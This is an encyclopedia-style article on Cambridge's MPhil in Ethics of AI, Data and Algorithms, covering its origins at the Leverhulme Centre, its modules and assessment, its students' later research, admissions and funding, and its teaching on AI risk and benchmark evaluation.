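# The Cambridge MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms

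## What the degree is and how it began

The MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms is a nine-month, full-time master's degree at the University of Cambridge. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge research centre that studies artificial intelligence and its effects on society, runs the course and does most of the teaching. Students study the ethical and social questions that AI and other digital technologies raise, and write essays and a dissertation on topics they choose. The first students started in October 2023.

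The course appears to have started in October 2023. The best evidence is the first students' testimonials on its page in the postgraduate prospectus, the University of Cambridge's *Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms*. Joseph Fennell wrote there in April 2024 that the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had been announced the previous November, a month after his cohort started. Jai Patel, writing in May 2024, called the same cohort the "inaugural group". The date also fits the University's calendar, since the autumn term began on 1 October 2023, according to its official gazette, the Cambridge University Reporter (2023).

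CFI had been publicising the degree since the winter before. On 2 December 2022, Ganesh (2022), a CFI researcher who taught on the centre's other master's course, told a mailing list of internet researchers about "a new MPhil" and gave 5 January as the funding deadline, which fits an intake the following October. CFI's *About the MPhil*, an early description of the course, gives application dates for the year beginning October 2024, but these are for the second round, not the first.

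### An MPhil, its terms and its supervisions

MPhil stands for Master of Philosophy, but Cambridge awards the degree in many fields, including archaeology, computational biology and polar studies, as the Cambridge University Reporter's *Regulations for examinations* (2025) show. The requirements also vary widely. From October 2025 the MPhil in Polar Studies required a dissertation of up to 20,000 words and two shorter assignments. A new MPhil in materials for the energy transition, starting the same month, combined a written examination with coursework, a talk, a literature review and a dissertation. The AI ethics degree is closer to the one in Polar Studies, since its students write essays and a dissertation and sit no written examinations.

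Applicants do not need a philosophy degree. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which it seems to have written before the course began, that the MPhil would not assume any particular technical background. It said that technical skill and some knowledge of philosophy or sociology would help.

The nine months cover the three terms of the Cambridge academic year: Michaelmas in autumn, Lent in winter and Easter in spring. In autumn 2026, the programme's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*, listed the core module and a first essay in Michaelmas, further modules and a longer essay in Lent, and the dissertation in Easter.

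On this degree, a "supervision" is a one-to-one meeting with an academic about a piece of the student's own work. Outside Cambridge, the word usually means the general oversight of a research student, but people at Cambridge also use it for a single meeting. Each essay has its own supervisions, and so does the dissertation. These meetings matter more than they would on a course with set questions, because students may write on anything within the programme's scope, whether or not a module has covered it. For some topics, the supervisor may therefore be the only teacher who deals with the subject at length. Before the launch, CFI expected most supervisors to come from its own staff and left open the possibility of arranging others from elsewhere in the University.

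### The centre and its first degree

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is several years older than its teaching. The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the centre on 3 December 2015, with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. The centre dates its establishment to 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reported in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that it was planned to last ten years.

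Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped develop the proposal that won the grant, was then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER works on dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. He said that CFI would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI and set it in a broader context, which included different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons. The University's announcement discussed at length the prospect of machines as intelligent as people, perhaps within the century, and quoted Stephen Hawking and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell on how much was at stake. CFI, which now teaches AI ethics, therefore grew partly out of worry about very capable AI, although its founders also promised work on short-term questions.

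The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was also interdisciplinary from the beginning. Its first director was the philosopher Huw Price, and his deputy was the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani. It had partner sites at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and at Berkeley under Russell. The 2015 announcement mentioned computer scientists, philosophers, social scientists and cognitive scientists. By autumn 2026 the Centre also listed legal scholars, designers, cultural theorists and policy researchers.

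CFI began teaching with a different degree, the Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society, a part-time course for people already in work. The centre shared it with the University's Institute of Continuing Education, which teaches adult students. In November 2020 they advertised on PhilJobs, a philosophy jobs site, for two part-time course leaders to develop and teach the new degree (*Course Co-Leader*). The first cohort was to start in October 2021. A student newspaper reported the launch under the headline *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*. The headline refers to the MSt, which came two years before the MPhil.

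The MSt's publicity differed in emphasis from the 2015 announcement. Stephen Cave, then CFI's executive director, said that everyone knew the story of AI rising up against humanity from films, but that many of the risks, such as bias and injustice, were much more immediate. Scientific Computing World listed workplace problems that the course would cover, including privacy, surveillance, algorithmic bias, misinformation and data governance, and gave engineers, policymakers, health administrators and HR managers as examples of the intended students. The change in emphasis is weak evidence of a change of mind at CFI, because a centre selling a course to such students has good reason to talk about problems they already have.

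By November 2023, according to Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, the MSt was drawing senior people from most of the major technology companies, along with lawyers, artists, journalists, and staff of city councils and the National Health Service. The MSt did not serve people who wanted a full year of research training or were heading for a doctorate, so CFI designed the MPhil for them. CFI says the two degrees differ in audience, time and choice.

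| | MSt in AI Ethics and Society | MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| First intake | October 2021 | October 2023 |
| Intended students | Professionals who want to understand AI ethics better while they work | People who want to do a PhD, or to research or teach AI ethics |
| Length | Two years, part-time | Nine months, full-time |
| Form of teaching | Online classes and week-long residential courses | Modules and supervisions over three Cambridge terms |
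| Choice | The same coursework for everyone before the dissertation | Students choose their seminars, and so their topics |

Students would probably notice the difference in choice most. MSt students all take the same coursework until the dissertation, whereas MPhil students can begin to specialise in the first term. The difference in audience has narrowed since CFI wrote that answer. On its autumn 2026 website, the centre invited applications from people who might go on to work in policy, government or industry, as well as from future doctoral students.

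### Claire Benn and the new MPhil

CFI needed academic staff to run a second degree. In August 2022, Chang (2022), in *faculty positions in Cambridge on the ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms*, told a mailing list of philosophers of science that the centre was looking for two assistant professors in the field the MPhil is named after. Applications closed on 10 September 2022, and Ganesh announced the degree less than three months later.

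The philosopher Claire Benn became assistant professor and course leader. She was very likely hired in this round, since the field and timing both fit, though the advertisement was published before anyone was appointed. The Faraday Institute in Cambridge, which lists her among its people, described her job as "developing and deploying" the new MPhil, which suggests that her job was to build the course as well as teach it.

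Benn had taken her PhD at Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy in 2014, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Claire Benn*. She then went to the Polonsky Academy, a centre for advanced study at the Van Leer Jerusalem Institute, and in 2019 moved to the Australian National University to join Humanising Machine Intelligence, a research project on AI. Her curriculum vitae also lists a project on moral skill and artificial intelligence that she co-directed while there, with a grant of $233,000 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

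Much of her research concerns supererogation, meaning acts that go beyond what duty requires, such as giving blood. She asks what makes an act supererogatory and what moral theory gains by having this category. In AI ethics, she uses the puzzles that new technology raises to improve moral theory, then takes the results back to the people who design and regulate the technology. When she built the MPhil, she was a moral philosopher with several years' experience of an AI project.

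### A new institute and a new listing

On 21 November 2023, seven weeks into the MPhil's first term, the University launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which brought together three research centres within the School of Arts and Humanities. Cave became its director. The University's launch article, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, says that CFI had "just launched" the MPhil and was keen to set up a PhD programme soon.

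Two of the three centres are CFI and CSER, where the idea for CFI had taken shape eight years earlier. CSER's director at the launch was Matthew Connelly, a historian who had arrived from Columbia University that summer. The Institute for Technology and Humanity still describes CSER's purpose as studying and mitigating risks of extinction or civilisational collapse. Besides AI, CSER's researchers work on engineered pandemics, climate change and very large volcanic eruptions.

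Unlike both, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) has researchers who build AI systems. Anna Korhonen, its director, described work in machine learning, language processing, computer vision and robotics that starts from what people need. One of its doctoral students, Aleesha Hamid, was developing algorithms to improve "eye typing", which lets people with severe motor disabilities write by moving their eyes. Korhonen also wanted AI to work in at least a thousand more languages, since tools such as ChatGPT mainly served the major ones.

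The Institute for Technology and Humanity says on its *About* page that it houses the centres together so that they can collaborate. This put the MPhil students' teachers in the same institute as specialists in catastrophic risk and engineers who build AI, although CFI continued to run the course.

In May 2024, more than five months after the launch of ITH, the University of Cambridge still listed both the MPhil and the MSt as "From the Faculty of Philosophy", while stating in the same entry that CFI ran the MPhil. By May 2026, the University had changed the MPhil's label to "From the Institute for Technology and Humanity" and added that CFI sits within the institute. The wording of the description was otherwise almost unchanged, so the new label looks like a change of administrative home and is not evidence that the course itself had changed.

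The old label reflected a formal tie, at least for the MSt. In a notice of March 2025, the University amended that degree's rules partly on the recommendation of the Faculty of Philosophy's Degree Committee, which oversees the faculty's postgraduate degrees. By May 2026, CFI no longer listed the MSt. That is weak evidence that the degree had closed, because CFI had always shared it with the Institute of Continuing Education, and the University could have been advertising it there.

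## The first year, 2023–24: modules, essays and students

The first students began with a compulsory module, "Introduction to the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms", which had eight sessions over four weeks. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Course Content*, an undated outline of the original course, the module had three parts and was also meant to get students from different disciplines used to reading and arguing together.

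The opening part introduced ethics and the history of AI. One of its questions was whether technology can be value-free. The answer affects who is to blame when things go wrong. If a program for sorting job applications is neutral until somebody uses it, the employer is responsible for an unfair result, but if the designers' choices already favour some applicants, the designers share that responsibility. Students also asked what roles people can have in relation to AI, and how those roles change the answers to ethical questions.

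The middle part covered current debates, such as how bias gets into an AI system and whether people should defer to AI on moral matters. Many people would accept a machine's arithmetic without checking it, but it is less clear that they should accept its answer on whether to break a promise. Other sessions dealt with power, the line between the virtual and the real, and the ethics of human-AI interaction.

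In the last part, students looked at what happens when AI is used across borders and cultures or affects very large numbers of people. Scale can create a problem that no single use has. If one recruiter has an odd prejudice, the good applicants he turns away can apply elsewhere, but if a thousand companies use a program with the same prejudice, it turns those applicants away at all of them. The module ended with moral disagreement and how to prepare for ethical problems that do not exist yet.

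### The electives

Students also had to attend at least four of eight electives, each lasting four weeks. The electives were unmarked and meant to give students ideas for their essays and dissertations. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scheduled four for the second half of Michaelmas and four for the first half of Lent, and would run an elective only if at least three people enrolled. Its list of electives is undated but very likely describes 2023–24, because Joseph Fennell, one of the first students, praised two of those listed, using their teachers' first names. On this timetable, the taught modules ended about halfway through the nine-month course.

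The list included electives on robot rights, AI evaluation and international governance. The other five dealt with gender, race, fairness, prediction and design.

Eleanor Drage and Apolline Taillandier taught Gender and AI, which presented feminist and queer thought as a basis for AI ethics. It covered feminist theories of knowledge, attempts to build "feminist AI", and a dispute between transhumanists and feminist posthumanists about the future of the human species. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Feminist posthumanists object, broadly, that the transhumanist idea of the "human" was never neutral.

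In Race, Colonialism and AI, Stephen Cave and Kerry McInerney asked how racism and empire shaped the technology industry and how they still affect AI. The reading included Afropessimism, which treats anti-Black racism as a foundation of modern society that reform cannot remove, and Indigenous Futurisms, which imagine the future from Indigenous points of view. Students applied these theories to surveillance and medicine. A historian of empire might ask why the police want a face recognition system, which an engineer would not learn by checking it for bias, such as more mistakes with darker skin.

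Miri Zilka's Ethical Considerations in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence was a core module on a master's degree in the Department of Engineering. AI ethics students took it alongside students on that degree. It had four one-hour seminars, plus a two-hour workshop for the AI ethics students. It covered algorithmic auditing, the testing of a system for bias and other faults, with examples from criminal justice, healthcare and finance. Zilka taught several technical and legal definitions of fairness and the tensions between them.

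### Why two definitions of fairness can conflict

The conflict follows from arithmetic, as an invented example shows. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. The defendants fall into two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates.

One common definition of fairness requires equal error rates. The program should flag the same share of reoffenders in each group, and the same share of non-reoffenders in each group. Another definition, called predictive parity, requires that the same share of flagged people in each group go on to reoffend. None of the three programs in the table satisfies both definitions.

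| Program | Group | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Flags that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| 1 | B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| 2 | A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| 2 | B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| 3 | A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 100 of 125 (80%) |
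| 3 | B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Program 1 has the same error rates for both groups. But group B contains fewer reoffenders to catch and more people who could be flagged by mistake, so half of the flags in group B are wrong, compared with a fifth in group A. A judge who treats every flag alike will be too hard on group B.

Program 2 fixes this by flagging fewer people in group B. A flag is now right 80% of the time in both groups. However, people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B (20% against 5%). Program 3 lowers group A's figure to 5%, matching group B, and keeps the flags equally reliable, but it flags only 20% of the reoffenders in group A, against 80% in group B.

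A formula shows why adjusting the program further does not help. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of reoffenders flagged and *f* the share of other people flagged. The share of flags that are correct is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, this share is higher in the group with the higher base rate, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or flags no reoffenders.

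Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness matters more, and the choice depends on what the court does with a flag. The base rates may also be wrong, because courts know about arrests and convictions, which are not the same as crimes. If the police watch group A more closely, its recorded rate will be higher even if the two groups behave alike. Zilka's elective stressed such problems, which are easy to miss without knowing the field the data come from.

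### Prediction and design

Claire Benn's elective, Ethics of AI Prediction, covered related questions in philosophy. Students questioned the assumption that more knowledge is good, or at worst neutral. They asked what counts as accurate, whether it is possible to know too much, and when sorting people into classes is a matter of policy as much as science. For the court's program, for example, deciding how high a risk deserves a flag is partly a policy decision.

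The elective on human-centred AI came from the Department of Computer Science and Technology. Alan Blackwell and Tomasz Hollanek taught the theory of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Students needed no programming or design experience. They discussed participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help to design it, and "more-than-human" design, which looks beyond human users. They also examined tools for influencing designers, such as checklists, policy briefs and cards for prompting ideas. The elective was one of the two Fennell singled out.

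### Essays and supervisions

Three essays and a short presentation formed Part 1 of the assessment, and the dissertation formed Part 2.

| Piece of work | Maximum length | Supervisions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Analysis Essay | 3,000 words | 1 |
| Research Essay 1 | 5,000 words | 2 |
| Research Essay 2 | 7,000 words | 3 |
| Dissertation | 12,000 words | 4 |

The total over the year was up to 27,000 words and ten hours of supervision. Students wrote the essays in Michaelmas and Lent and did most of the dissertation work in Easter Term. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, they also met twice a week from late Lent to present and discuss their dissertation research.

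This design rewards students who can find a good question and sustain a long argument. It also lets them try an unfamiliar subject in a short essay, then return to it at greater length or drop it. It does much less to check what they learned in class. The University of Cambridge has listed the degree's outcomes as including a deeper knowledge of the history, philosophy and theory of AI and an understanding of what current and future technologies can do. A student could earn excellent marks for four pieces on medical law without showing much of either, so an employer would learn more from the titles of a graduate's essays than from the list of modules. The design may still suit people preparing for a doctorate, the degree's original audience.

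### The first intake

About 27 students took the course in its first year. This is a count of the profiles on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms (ADA)*, not an official total. The page has a group photo of the "2024 MPhil cohort", but the profiles include Fennell and Jai Patel, who were both in the first intake, and Valena Reich. *Valena Reich*, a profile by Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that funded her, lists her under 2023.

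The students' backgrounds were as mixed as CFI had hoped. One had worked on educational technology and AI policy in Israel's education ministry, and another had worked on eight Australian elections and the country's campaign for same-sex marriage. A third had just finished a degree in computer science, history and literature at Harvard. Their planned topics were too varied for eight electives to cover, and included negligence in medical AI and self-driving cars, Indian philosophy of mind, machine creativity, religion and AI, and the prevention of extreme suffering in the far future.

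Three of these students described the course for the University of Cambridge's postgraduate prospectus in April and May 2024. All three accounts are positive, and the University chose them for a page meant for applicants. Their details are useful, but they aren't evidence of how satisfied the other students were. The three students were also still on the course, so they could not yet judge how it would serve them afterwards.

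Fennell, who had studied philosophy at Cambridge as an undergraduate, liked that lectures served as starting points for essays, which he found less pressured than taking notes for an exam. He also liked that later work counted for more, because students could explore widely early on, while less was at stake. He wrote that Benn ran career clinics and regularly emailed students about PhD openings. He warned only that applicants should not expect a comprehensive course, and mentioned the small amount of teaching on law.

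A student in the first intake wrote that she had learned a lot from having classmates from different cultures, disciplines and professions. She valued the freedom to choose her own topics, which she used to write about the overlap between AI, ethics, law and philosophy.

Patel's account is the most striking. He had expected to need many years after graduating to get into a career in AI, but before the course ended he had secured a full-time job at the UK AI Safety Institute and offers of research fellowships. He credited the people he met through the degree and the degree's value as a signal to employers. He is the only source for the job, though there is no particular reason to doubt him. It is harder to judge how much the degree contributed, because someone with several competitive offers might have done well without it. The institute was also only about six months old, so it was probably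 hiring quickly.

Patel also wrote that postgraduate study is costly for many people and that he was lucky to be able to pay for it. He thought that without the place he would probably have gone into a conventional career for financial security. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reprinted a shortened version of his account on its 2026 website, without the remarks about money.

### Papers and careers after the course

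Raphael Hernandes, a Brazilian data journalist, is the clearest case of a student whose coursework led to published research. In the University of Cambridge's *The researcher analysing far-right rhetoric on Facebook*, he said that his first research project on the MPhil tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can be trusted to label data. That closely matches *LLMs left, right, and center*, a July 2024 paper by Hernandes and Giulio Corsi, who was a researcher at CFI, although the paper does not mention the degree.

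They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the web addresses of 5,877 news sources and asked it to place each on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. GPT-4 had no internet access and could decline to answer. They then compared its ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff rate news outlets. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. But GPT-4 rated only 1,975 of the sources, about a third. The correlation covers only those, although the paper reports it with the full sample size.

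GPT-4 more often gave no rating to obscure sites and those near the political centre, so its labels alone would make the press look more polarised than the human ratings do. Hernandes and Corsi concluded that the model should supplement human judgement rather than replace it.

Hernandes later joined a Guardian investigation of Facebook groups linked to people charged with online offences during the riots in Britain in summer 2024. The team sorted thousands of posts by their rhetoric, and he said his Cambridge training had helped him design the tests for this. The investigation was shortlisted for the 2026 European Press Prize. Hernandes was not a typical student, since he graduated with distinction and won the Huw Price Prize for the best overall performance on the MPhil, according to the European Press Prize's *Raphael Hernandes*. He went on to a PhD at Cambridge.

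Two more papers followed in October 2024. For *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) collected 143,976 Google news search results from Brazil, the UK and the US in March and April 2024. A single page of results usually had a good mix of sources, but across all the searches, 2.1% of the outlets supplied half of the results. A reader could therefore find each search varied and still see the same few outlets repeatedly.

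The other paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024), analysed 3,560 articles. The largest topic, with 1,089 articles, was the use of AI at work. The articles mentioned racism only 52 times. The paper cites Cave's research on stories about AI and discusses digital colonialism, so its subject matter is close to that of the elective he taught with McInerney.

Either paper could have begun as an essay or a dissertation. Hernandes designed both studies and did the analysis, and the ethics committee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) approved the data collection for the Google audit. But he was a part-time research assistant at CFI while a student, and the papers could equally have come from that job.

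Abdullah Hasan Safir also stayed at Cambridge, starting a PhD in interdisciplinary design in 2024, according to Gates Cambridge's *Abdullah Hasan Safir*. That year, in *Sultan After AI*, Safir (2024) tried to reproduce four works by the Bangladeshi artist S. M. Sultan with the image generator DALL·E 3, revising his prompts step by step. He wanted to know whether such tools help artists from the Global South. Blackwell and Hollanek, who taught the design elective, were among his advisers, so the project may have grown out of the course. BritCHI 2025 accepted a paper on it. Later, as a doctoral student, he was also the first author of a paper arguing that AI ethics treats people in the Global South as outsiders, according to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025).

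Edward Kembery moved towards AI policy. He is very probably the lead author of a December 2024 paper, since the name matches and his student profile mentioned the safe regulation of AI. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argued that governments and companies lack the evidence to decide who should have what kind of access to an AI model. Letting the public chat with a model, for example, carries different risks from letting people download and modify it. Kembery and his co-authors wanted evaluators to test models under each kind of access. The paper credits the ERA Fellowship, a research fellowship, and not the MPhil, so it is better evidence of what Kembery did after the course than of what he wrote on it.

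## The degree since 2024: structure, staff and admission

In autumn 2026, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's website for the programme said that students starting in October 2027 would write two essays, of 4,000 and 8,000 words, and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words. The first students had to produce four pieces of work rather than three. The maximum for the year has fallen from 27,000 words to 24,000.

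Cambridge still promises ten hours of one-to-one supervision, so each piece now gets an average of three hours and twenty minutes, up from two and a half hours. But students have one fewer essay in which to experiment. A student who dislikes the topic of the first essay can now try only one more before the dissertation, compared with two in 2023–24.

The dissertation counts for half of the final mark. The two essays and a presentation of work in progress appear to make up the rest, though the University does not say how much each counts. Its directory entry also allows in general terms for written examinations, posters and projects, but the University does not list any of these as a requirement for this degree. Examiners may call a student to an oral examination, but normally do not.

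It is unclear when CFI dropped the fourth piece, but it could have been in any year from 2024–25 onwards. Under rules that took effect on 1 October 2025, published in the Cambridge University Reporter (2026), only the dissertation has a fixed maximum length. The Arts and Humanities Interdisciplinary Education Committee decides on the other assessments and can now change the essays without a change in the published rules, so the rules don't show when the new pattern began. They were part of a University-wide reform, which the Cambridge University Reporter's *Assessment Formats Ordinance* (2025) applied to degrees including finance and film studies.

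### Classes and the technical module

The core module has 12 hours of seminars and each elective has six, so a student who attends the minimum of four electives gets 36 hours. The later seminars on dissertation research add about 24 more. With supervisions, the total is roughly 70 hours of teaching over nine months, so students do most of their work alone.

The most useful addition is probably a technical module, which CFI recommends but does not require. It is meant to give students a feel for how AI systems work. CFI lists regression and classification (predicting a number or a category), reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and large language models among the programme's topics. A student who argues that banks must explain why their software refused a loan, for example, will make a much better argument if they know what kind of software it is. A clerk could read out a short formula,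 but nobody could read out the millions of adjustable numbers in a neural network.

The new technical module is optional and does not appear in the University's directory. CFI describes the four electives as "additional", which suggests that the module does not count towards them. In 2023–24, the closest option listed was Miri Zilka's elective on fairness and auditing.

CFI also describes livelier classes than its early outlines did, though the first students may have had some of these too. Students argue different sides of a current controversy in debates, and also hold "anti-debates", in which they try to reach the truth together and nobody wins. Small teams research a question and present their findings, and some classes use role-play.

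CFI argues that students cannot learn to argue on their feet or work in a team "alone at home with a chatbot". That is a good reason to come to class, but only the presentation clearly counts towards the mark, so a student who debates badly but writes well should still get a good degree.

### Designing a stream

Beyond the core module, students can build what CFI calls a "stream", a personal specialism made up of the electives they attend, the topics they write about and the expertise they develop. There are no fixed tracks. CFI gives three examples of streams: AI safety and governance; ethics, justice and society, which includes fairness, critical theory and the relations between people and AI; and policy and regulation, which includes law, labour markets and the design of regulators.

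A student interested in AI's effect on work, for example, might attend electives on economics and policy, write the first essay on automated hiring and the second on the monitoring of warehouse staff, then write a dissertation on how trade unions should negotiate over such software. The student could call this stream "AI and labour" and, as CFI suggests, put it on a CV.

CFI sets no requirements for a stream, so the name on a CV is the student's own description and not a separate qualification. A stream also does not guarantee teaching on its subject, because CFI says that streams do not correspond one-to-one to modules, and the electives change every year. Law, on which Joseph Fennell had found little teaching, now appears in one of the example streams. In a year without a law elective, a student could still build a legal stream from essays if a suitable supervisor was available.

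### Who runs and teaches the course

Claire Benn, by then an associate professor, was still director of the MPhil in May 2026, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*. Lucius Caviola, an assistant professor in social science, was director of admissions. Rachel Adams held Stephen Cave's old post as executive director of CFI. Cave had become CFI's academic director and co-directed the institute with Anna Korhonen.

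The institute also listed Eleanor Drage and Maya Indira Ganesh as programme co-directors at CFI but did not name the programme. It may be the MSt, which Ganesh had taught on. William Chan, a teaching fellow and data ethics consultant, contributed to both degrees, according to the University of Cambridge's *Residentials in Cambridge*, online by May 2025.

These roles may have changed since May 2026. The programme's autumn website lists no director or teachers, and CFI says it will confirm the coming year's staff closer to the start of the course. People applying for 2027–28 must therefore do so without knowing who will teach the degree or which electives will run.

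Applicants do not need to find a supervisor before they apply. After admission, students receive a list of possible supervisors and approach them with help from the course staff. A student may have a different supervisor for each of the three pieces of work. CFI says its own researchers supervise the dissertations, so applicants with an unusual topic may want to check the staff's research interests before applying, even though they cannot reserve a supervisor.

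### Applying for October 2027

The University of Cambridge asks applicants for two references, a transcript, a CV, two samples of written work, a statement of purpose and a research proposal. Some must also prove their proficiency in English. All applicants fill in a questionnaire about their earlier education, which the University uses to put their results in context.

The University strongly recommends two academic references for people who have recently left higher education, but will accept one academic and one professional. Those who left more than six years ago may use two professional referees. CFI's website lists two academic references as the requirement, which could needlessly put off applicants with long careers.

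The writing samples must be separate pieces of 2,500 to 5,000 words each. They may be on any subject, although the University prefers academic work on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. The samples are probably the hardest requirement for engineers, who may not have written any essays. The statement of purpose is about 600 words. The proposal, of at most 500 words, sets out a question for one of the course essays or the dissertation and a way to approach it. Students do not have to follow it later.

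Applicants should have or expect a First Class degree, the top class of British bachelor's degree, or its equivalent abroad. Those who do not can explain why the University should consider them anyway. For the October 2024 intake, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also wanted the first degree to include work directly related to the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, but again allowed an explanation from those without it. The current form includes a question about applicants' experience of studying the subject but does not specify that it must come from their degree, which is a little more welcoming to people who came to AI ethics late.

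CFI said in 2023 that it did not typically interview applicants, and the University's current account of the selection process mentions no interviews. Admission therefore probably depends almost entirely on the application documents.

The dates have followed a similar pattern in three of the admission rounds:

| | October 2024 entry | October 2026 entry | October 2027 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications open | 4 September 2023 | 3 September 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
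| Gates Cambridge deadline, US round | 11 October 2023 | 15 October 2025 | 14 October 2026 |
| University funding deadline | 5 December 2023 | 3 December 2025 | 8 December 2026 |
| Applications close | 26 March 2024 | 26 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 |

Sources differ on the last date in the table. In October 2026, CFI's website for the programme gave December as the deadline for all applications, not only for funding. In late October, the University's directory also gave a closing date of 8 December, but by 23 November the University had changed it to 28 February 2027. The University probably extended or corrected the deadline after CFI wrote its page, especially as the previous round also closed in late February.

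The later date is therefore very likely right for applicants who can pay for themselves. But the University warns that some courses close early, so applying by 8 December is safer. Anyone who wants University funding must apply by that date anyway.

The course nominates one applicant in the October round for Gates Cambridge scholarships, who can expect an admissions decision in December. The others are considered with the people who apply by the funding deadline, and both groups can expect to hear in February. The University gives no decision date for later applications, but in the round for 2024 entry, people who applied by the March deadline could expect to wait until early June.

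### Fees and funding

Applicants can find the MPhil's fee with the calculator in the directory, as the University's overview, teaching and application pages for the course do not give it. The calculator takes account of fee status, which broadly means whether the University charges an applicant as a home or overseas student. Its figure for this course is more reliable than fees on course-listing sites, which may be old or belong to another degree.

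The University of Cambridge estimated living costs of £14,895 for a nine-month MPhil at its Judge Business School starting in October 2026. The AI ethics degree also lasts nine months, so its living costs should be similar. The business school's fee of £42,468 can't be used to estimate the AI ethics degree's fee, because fees differ between courses.

CFI says only that scholarships and financial aid "may be available" on the programme's website. The University of Cambridge describes the general procedure in its guidance for another MPhil. Applicants tick a box in the online application by the funding deadline, and the University considers them for every award they are eligible for. It also warns that competition is very strong and advises them to look for outside funding. An applicant may therefore be offered a place without the money to take it up.

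### Students since 2024

Much less is known about later students than about the first intake. On its autumn 2026 website, CFI quotes one student from 2024–25, Mathilda Mulert, who praised the freedom to research whatever interested her and said that developing her own ideas had made her realise she wanted to do a PhD. This is only one account, but it suggests that students in the second year still had the freedom the first intake had liked.

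The other testimonials, on the CFI and University sites, all come from the first intake. These pages do not give the size of any later cohort or the number of applicants, so they do not show whether the course has grown or become harder to get into. No testimonial is clearly from someone who took the three-piece version of the course.

### Going on to the PhD

In 2023 CFI was keen to set up a doctoral programme, and it now has one, the PhD in AI and Society. The programme covers ethics, governance, law, and the effects of AI on politics and the economy. Doctoral students write a thesis of up to 80,000 words, more than six times the length of the MPhil dissertation. They start on probation and must pass a first-year review, which consists of a written report and an oral examination. They can sit in on MPhil modules if their supervisor agrees.

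The University of Cambridge calls the PhD a natural next step for graduates of the MPhil, but they have to apply separately and compete on equal terms with all other applicants, including people who have no master's degree. The University also describes the PhD as a next step from the MSt. The MSt was absent from CFI's pages in May 2026 but had not closed, since the University still listed it among the institute's seven postgraduate courses that September.

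The timetable is awkward for MPhil students who want to go straight on to the PhD. Those who started the MPhil on 1 October 2026 have until 8 December, less than ten weeks, to apply for University funding for a PhD starting the following October. By then they may have no marks from the course, and their referees at CFI will barely know them. Those who don't need University funding have until 4 May 2027, still before they submit the dissertation at the end of Easter Term. Students who want to apply with a finished dissertation and a final mark have to take a year out.

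## AI risk and governance in the teaching, 2023 to 2026

In 2023–24, three of the eight electives dealt with the safety, governance or moral status of advanced AI. John Burden taught the evaluation of AI systems, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin ran a strategy game about international governance, and Henry Shevlin taught a module on artificial sentience and robot rights. Students largely decided how much of this to study. They had to take at least four electives, which could include all three of these or none, and they could write any number of their four essays on AI risk.

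All students learned a little about AI risk in the core module, because its last part covered future problems. The module also covered the role imagination can play in understanding them, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The term "catastrophic risk" does not appear in the module outline.

### What a benchmark score can hide

Burden's elective covered the faults of current AI testing, some alternative methods, and the difficulty of testing larger and more capable systems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) covered much the same subjects a few months later, so it is probably a good guide to what he taught.

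A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. The usual score is a system's average result across the tasks. Burden argues that people test a system mainly to predict how it will behave in use, and that an average leaves out most of the information they need for this.

He often uses mazes as an example. Suppose a program solves every maze up to 20 squares wide and fails on every larger one (the numbers are invented). It scores 90% on a test with 90 small mazes and 10 large ones, but the same program scores 30% on a test with 30 small mazes and 70 large ones. A user can't tell from either score whether the program will solve a maze 15 squares wide, but can tell from the size limit.

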